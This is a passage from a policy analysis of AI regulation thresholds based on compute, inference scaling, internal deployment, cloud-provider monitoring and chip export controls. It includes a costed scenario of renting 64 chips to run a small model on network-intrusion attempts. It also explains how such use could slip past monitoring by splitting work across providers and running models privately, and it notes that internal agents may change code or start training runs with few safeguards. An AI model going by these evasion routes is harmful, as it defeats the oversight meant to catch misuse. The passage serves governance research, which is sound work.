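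OpenAI's recent models show that a better model can use less training compute than its predecessor. Epoch AI's ranges for GPT-4.5's chips and training time give 0.8–3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP at 25% utilisation, so it probably exceeded the threshold in California's SB 53. GPT-5's final run used less compute, largely because of reasoning techniques, and may have fallen below the threshold. SB 53 requires a transparency report only for models above the threshold. OpenAI could still have duties under the law because of GPT-4.5, but it might not have to publish anything about GPT-5, which is more capable.

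The laws also differ on models that a company keeps for itself. Ord points out that the EU's threshold triggers oversight only when a company places the model on the EU market. A developer could therefore use inference to train stronger models internally without anyone outside knowing. California requires large developers to submit summaries of their assessments of the risks from using models internally, normally every three months, so its law covers some models that the EU's rules would miss, despite its higher threshold.

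### How many models exceed each line

When the Commission published its guidelines in July 2025, Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above the lowest threshold, 10²³ FLOP, and another 126 that might exceed it, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*. In June 2025, Epoch AI counted just over 30 models above the EU's systemic-risk threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP.

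Far fewer models exceed 10²⁶, and there is no reliable public count. Ostrovsky puts a recent leading model at around that figure, so small differences in what a developer counts as training compute could affect whether a model exceeds the threshold. Grok 4 and GPT-4.5 probably exceed it, based on the estimates above.

The thresholds are fixed, so more models exceed them as training compute grows. Ord cites Epoch AI's estimate that pre-training compute grew about fivefold a year from 2020 to 2024. At that rate, a developer that uses a tenth as much compute as the leaders would reach their current level in about 17 months. Growth has since slowed, so it would take longer. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 will exceed 10²⁶.

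The European Commission can change the EU's 10²⁵ threshold through secondary legislation. California's Department of Technology must recommend to the legislature each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to revise the state's definitions. Raising a threshold would keep the list of regulated models short, but it would also exempt more models that can do dangerous work when a user pays for enough inference.

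## Rules that could follow the running of models

Under a law that counts only training compute, the amount of compute used to run a model doesn't affect its legal status. Several proposals would use a different trigger, such as whether the model was trained to reason at length, what abilities it shows in tests, the developer's size, or the chips that run the model.

A small developer publishes a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model trained with 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about a third of the EU's threshold and a thirtieth of California's. Someone then rents 64 H100 chips for 30 days, which costs about $92,000 at $2 per chip-hour. At 10% utilisation, the chips process about 256 billion tokens. That allows 256 million tokens for each of 1,000 attempts to break into computer networks, while AISI allowed 100 million per attempt on The Last Ones.

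The simplest change, adding running compute to training compute, wouldn't help here. The whole month takes 1.6 × 10²² FLOP, or half a per cent of what the model took to train. A trillion ordinary chatbot replies take about 10²⁶ FLOP, so a law that counted inference this way would apply to popular chatbots and miss the attacker. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* raises the broader objection that current thresholds regulate dangerous objects, while a threshold that included inference would have to regulate dangerous uses, which is harder.

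### Why inference is harder to watch

A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP that lasts 100 days needs about 47,000 H100s at 25% utilisation. By Epoch AI's conversion, those chips draw about 68 megawatts, while the 64 chips in the example draw about 93 kilowatts. Caputo (2025) explains that regulators can identify the companies doing such large training runs by tracking the resources they need, and can roughly predict a model's abilities from its scale.

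Those 64 chips don't need to be in the same building. The model's parameters take up 32 gigabytes at one byte each, and an H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so every chip can run its own copy. The user could rent eight chips from each of eight companies in different countries. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) describes networks such as Petals that split even a single request among computers with different owners.

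The work also looks ordinary from outside, because a security company checking its clients' software would produce the same long runs and repeated attempts. To tell the two apart, someone would probably have to read the prompts. Ansari notes that monitoring individual requests intrudes on users' privacy much more than monitoring a training run does.

Suppliers can notice and limit a customer who wants thousands of agents, but they have much less control over one who needs agents to succeed only a few times. By the earlier estimate of about 17 Kimi K2.6 agents per four H200 chips, 10,000 agents would need around 2,350 chips. At the $13,200 a month that one company paid for four H200s, renting them would cost $7.8 million a month. Few suppliers have that many chips to spare, because AI chips already use nearly all the high-bandwidth memory that manufacturers produce. Ansari adds that the largest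 models have usually needed tightly connected clusters, although newer designs and decentralised networks are reducing that need.

### A lower threshold for reasoning models

Ord suggests keeping the threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP of pre-training for most models and adding a lower one, perhaps 10²⁴, for models whose post-training prepares them to use a lot of compute at inference. Developers would still count the compute themselves. The lower threshold would cover some small models that are stronger than their training compute suggests. According to *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), OpenAI's o3-mini, for example, matched the full-size o1 in mathematics and coding within months but probably took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train.

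The lower threshold would also cover the model in the example. Its duties would fall on the developer before publication, while the developer could still keep the parameters private. The person who later rents the chips would have no duties.

Ord accepts that a second threshold would make the rules more complex and less clear. It would also affect developers with modest budgets. Olmo 3 cost only $2.75 million to make, but its Think version would be above the lower threshold. The Instruct version might be exempt. Legislators could limit the burden by requiring only standard tests at the lower threshold and adding further duties if the results are worrying.

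Developers could easily avoid the rule, however. The s1 paper trained a Qwen model to reason at length for about $14. A developer could publish a model without reasoning training and leave that step to its users. To close this gap, the law would have to cover any model that someone could cheaply train to reason, and so apply to far more models.

### Tests with generous inference budgets

Regulators could instead use a model's abilities as the trigger. Ord proposes tests that assume a large inference budget, which would fit the European Commission's existing power to designate models. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, wants Congress to have a federal standards centre develop a definition based on the abilities relevant to the risks. According to ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, the Trump administration already regularly prevents the release of advanced models on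 criteria it hasn't specified.

The closest thing to a rule about inference is the EU's Code of Practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act. According to Kwon and Casper's *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), signatories must evaluate models with systemic risk throughout their life, including when inference compute crosses set levels. They must also update their reports to regulators when capabilities change materially, and the Code lists increased inference compute as one possible cause. But the developer judges whether a change is material, and several small increases could add up to a large one without prompting a new report.

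The burden of a testing rule depends heavily on the size of the test budget. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) suggests starting from what an actor with given resources could get out of the model in a given time. For the model in the example, that could mean a month on 64 chips. The model cost about $7.9 million to train at 25% utilisation, so the test would add just over 1% to that cost. Testing what a criminal group with $1 million could do would add about 13%. A small developer might object to adding 13%, but is unlikely to object to 1%.

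Even a generous test can miss abilities that users find later. A change of harness raised GPT-6 Astra's score at maximum effort from 63% to 99% on ARC-AGI-3. Goemans and colleagues also cite a new way of combining attempts that let a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model perform about as well as o3-mini at high effort. They recommend testing again when such methods appear. The provider of a hosted model can then add restrictions, but for a published model, a new test can only help defenders prepare.

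Ball and Ramakrishnan worry that developers will have a reason not to look for dangerous abilities if finding one brings legal duties. Compulsory testing would remove much of that incentive, especially if outsiders ran the tests, but the law would then need another way to decide which developers must be tested, such as a low compute threshold.

The Code's rules on systemic risk would not currently apply to the model in the example unless the Commission designated it. Designation might be difficult because the Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. A model could become good enough to attack ordinary networks and still be well behind the frontier.

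### Rules for large developers

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate companies instead of individual models. Their sample text covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. They offer the figure as an example and say a law could count spending on compute instead. Regulators could check the amount against company accounts.

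OpenAI, with $19.18 billion of R&D expenses in 2025, would be far above the threshold. Anthropic would also be covered, since it reportedly spent $4.1 billion on training compute alone. The rules would apply to GPT-5 even if its final training run took less than 10²⁶ FLOP. They would also cover risks that don't belong to any one model, such as poor protection of a valuable algorithm or careless vetting of staff.

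This approach avoids some awkward questions about what counts as training. If a model keeps learning while customers use it, the compute used to run it is also training compute. If a large model discovers a better design and the developer uses that design to train a small model, legislators have to decide whether the small model inherits the large one's status. Under Ball and Ramakrishnan's scheme, a company could report at regular intervals on new abilities in any of its models, and report major decisions in between.

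A company might try to evade the rule by splitting its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law already have ways of treating related companies as one, and that evasion would be obvious in an industry with so few firms at the frontier. Another objection is that the rule would miss dangerous models from smaller developers. They argue that the largest developers would still need special rules, but admit that they have no very good answer for the rest. They would favour massive investment in protecting critical infrastructure if dangerous abilities spread widely.

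The example falls within that gap, because the small developer spends less than $1 billion and the user may not develop models at all. If a company the size of Meta had published the same model, the rule would apply to the company but still not to the user. MiniMax and Z.ai, which spent hundreds of millions of dollars on R&D compute in 2025, would probably be below the threshold too. A law can reduce this problem by combining triggers, for instance by covering any company that spends $1 billion or trains a model above a compute threshold.

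The US government was considering a related idea in 2026. An article in Lawfare describes a self-regulatory organisation for AI whose rules would legally bind every frontier developer. The organisation would enforce the rules itself, and developers could appeal to a government supervisor and then to the federal courts. The rules could cover inference, but only at companies required to join.

### Models used only inside a company

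Developer-based rules matter most for models that a company never sells. Running these models can be expensive, as the rapid growth in OpenAI's own use of coding agents suggests, and can have large consequences. Kwon and Casper explain that internal models may have fewer safeguards than public ones and may be able to change the company's code or start training runs. Outsiders have no user reports or independent tests to show what these models can do.

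The table gives Kwon and Casper's reading of the main laws and one federal bill in January 2026.

| Law or bill | How it reaches internal use | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | May cover systems a company puts into service for its own use; requires reports of serious incidents throughout a model's life | Detailed model reports are due only when a model goes on the market |
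| California's SB 53 | Large developers must assess catastrophic risks from internal use and send the state confidential summaries every quarter | Doesn't define "extensive" internal use; no independent check of the summaries |
| New York's RAISE Act | Nearly the same duties, plus registration of large developers | Registration identifies developers, but not their internal models |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill | Developers must hand over code, data and parameters on request | The ban on non-compliant deployment covers only release outside the company |

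Whether the EU's AI Act covers models used only inside a company is disputed. Ord assumes that a model has to reach the EU market before the Act's duties apply. Kwon and Casper point to a passage under which a general-purpose model counts as placed on the market once its provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service. Since the Act's definition of putting into service includes a company's own use, they think most working internal models in the EU would qualify. The exemption for systems made solely for scientific research shouldn't cover a model that helps to build commercial products. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) treats the question as open.

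Laws in California and New York avoid that dispute by explicitly covering internal use, but only for developers above set compute and revenue thresholds. These developers must review their risk assessments before using a frontier model "extensively" inside the company. Kwon and Casper note that neither law specifies whether "extensively" refers to how long or how much the company uses the model, or how far it relies on the results.

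A state could use inference records to define "extensive" internal use, for example as use above a set number of chip-hours a month. Developers could report their chip-hours, and auditors could compare the reports with records of their chips. The amount of use is a crude guide to risk, because one agent with permission to start training runs may be more dangerous than thousands that correct spelling. A second trigger for agents with such permissions would partly solve this problem.

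None of these rules would affect the person with 64 chips, who uses someone else's model in private and has no developer's revenue.

### Cloud providers and their customers

Cloud companies know who rents their chips, so they could check large customers much as banks check theirs. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), Ansari's companion paper, describes a scheme in which providers verify a customer's identity, owners and stated purpose. Egan and Heim propose a version in which providers also add up each customer's chip-hours and set warnings at fractions of a legal threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code.

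This works better for training than for inference. A training run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 11 million H100-hours at 25% utilisation, while the user in the example needs about 46,000, or 0.4% as many. A threshold low enough to include this user would also include many others, since the 16 million H100-equivalents that may have been running at the end of 2025 could supply 250,000 rentals of the same size. The user could also stay below any threshold by splitting the work among providers, unless the providers shared their records.

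Goemans and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, a developer whose parent company sells cloud services, consider three kinds of monitoring:

- Identity checks, which critics have called incompatible with privacy rules.
- Automatic checks of what customers ask, which would keep logs for inspection only when a precise filter finds signs of misuse.
- Searches for unusual patterns of computing, such as a sudden rise in inference.

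They doubt that misuse would need enough inference to stand out, and think the methods would work best together. For example, a spike in computing might justify a closer look if a filter had also found suspicious content and the customer had no known legitimate purpose.

Content filters are practical mainly when the provider runs the model. Ansari found that 15 of 20 mechanisms for monitoring, verifying or controlling inference already had some commercial basis, but concluded that no mechanism was adequate against a state that runs the model itself. The ratings are mostly one researcher's judgement. A second rater checked seven of them and agreed on five. The four providers surveyed all record the tokens in each request. OpenAI normally keeps abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days, though approved customers can opt out of having their content retained.

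The user in the example rents bare chips and runs the model privately. The provider can see who is paying and how heavily the chips are being used, but it can't easily read the prompts. Goemans and colleagues say that checking content here might require advances in confidential computing, which protects data while a computer processes it. Identity records could still help investigators after an attack, and may deter a user who knows about them.

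US legislators have proposed a milder measure. The Cloud Security Act, which Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced in June 2026, would let cloud companies report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). Voluntary reporting does not require constant surveillance, but it depends on providers noticing suspicious activity.

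### Export controls on chips and remote access

Export controls apply before anyone runs a model. Whether a sale needs a licence depends on the chip's specification and the customer's country or ownership, and the US Bureau of Industry and Security decides who gets one. A control aimed at inference would have to cover memory as well as arithmetic speed. The Nvidia H200, for example, is no faster than the H100 at arithmetic, but it is better suited to generating text because it has 141 gigabytes of memory instead of 80 and can fetch data about 40% faster.

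The United States loosened its controls on such chips in January 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for some exports to China. The law firm Baker McKenzie lists the H200 among the eligible chips. Exporters must show that there is enough supply for US customers, have the chips tested in the United States, and provide for customer checks and safeguards on remote access. They must also list intended remote users in China, Russia and several other countries, according to PolicyRisk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached*.

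Later measures tightened the rules on who may use the chips. In May, the Bureau said that companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China need a licence even for deliveries outside China (Rosenbaum and Levitt, 2026). In September, Democratic senators pressed President Trump over his dealings with Xi Jinping, amid the dispute described in Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026).

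On 16 November, the US Commerce Department issued an interim rule to limit remote access to advanced chips and servers from certain countries, according to Political Wire's *U.S. Moves to Limit Remote Access to Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Kurland's *New Export Controls on Remote Access* (2026) describes China as the target. The rule requires licences for certain cloud operations and expands controls on chip exports to five countries, including Brazil, Radar Digital's *US restricts remote access to AI chips and data centers* (2026) reports. The limits on remote access matter for inference because renting chips abroad had been a way around controls on buying them.

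Ord expects chip controls, customer checks and data-centre monitoring to become less effective as inference grows, because more companies can supply the computing. This argument is convincing for small workloads, but the shortage of memory and advanced chips makes the controls more effective for large ones. A company that wants to run a million agents can't easily replace a large cluster with scattered older machines, even if it already has the model. Export controls could therefore restrict how widely a Chinese developer deploys agents, including agents based on models below every training threshold.

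Their effect on the user with 64 chips depends mostly on who and where that user is. A French user who rents from a French provider would probably need no licence. A user controlled from China might need one under the November rule, but could try to rent through a company registered elsewhere. The provider would then have to find out who really owned that company, the same identity check that the cloud proposals require.
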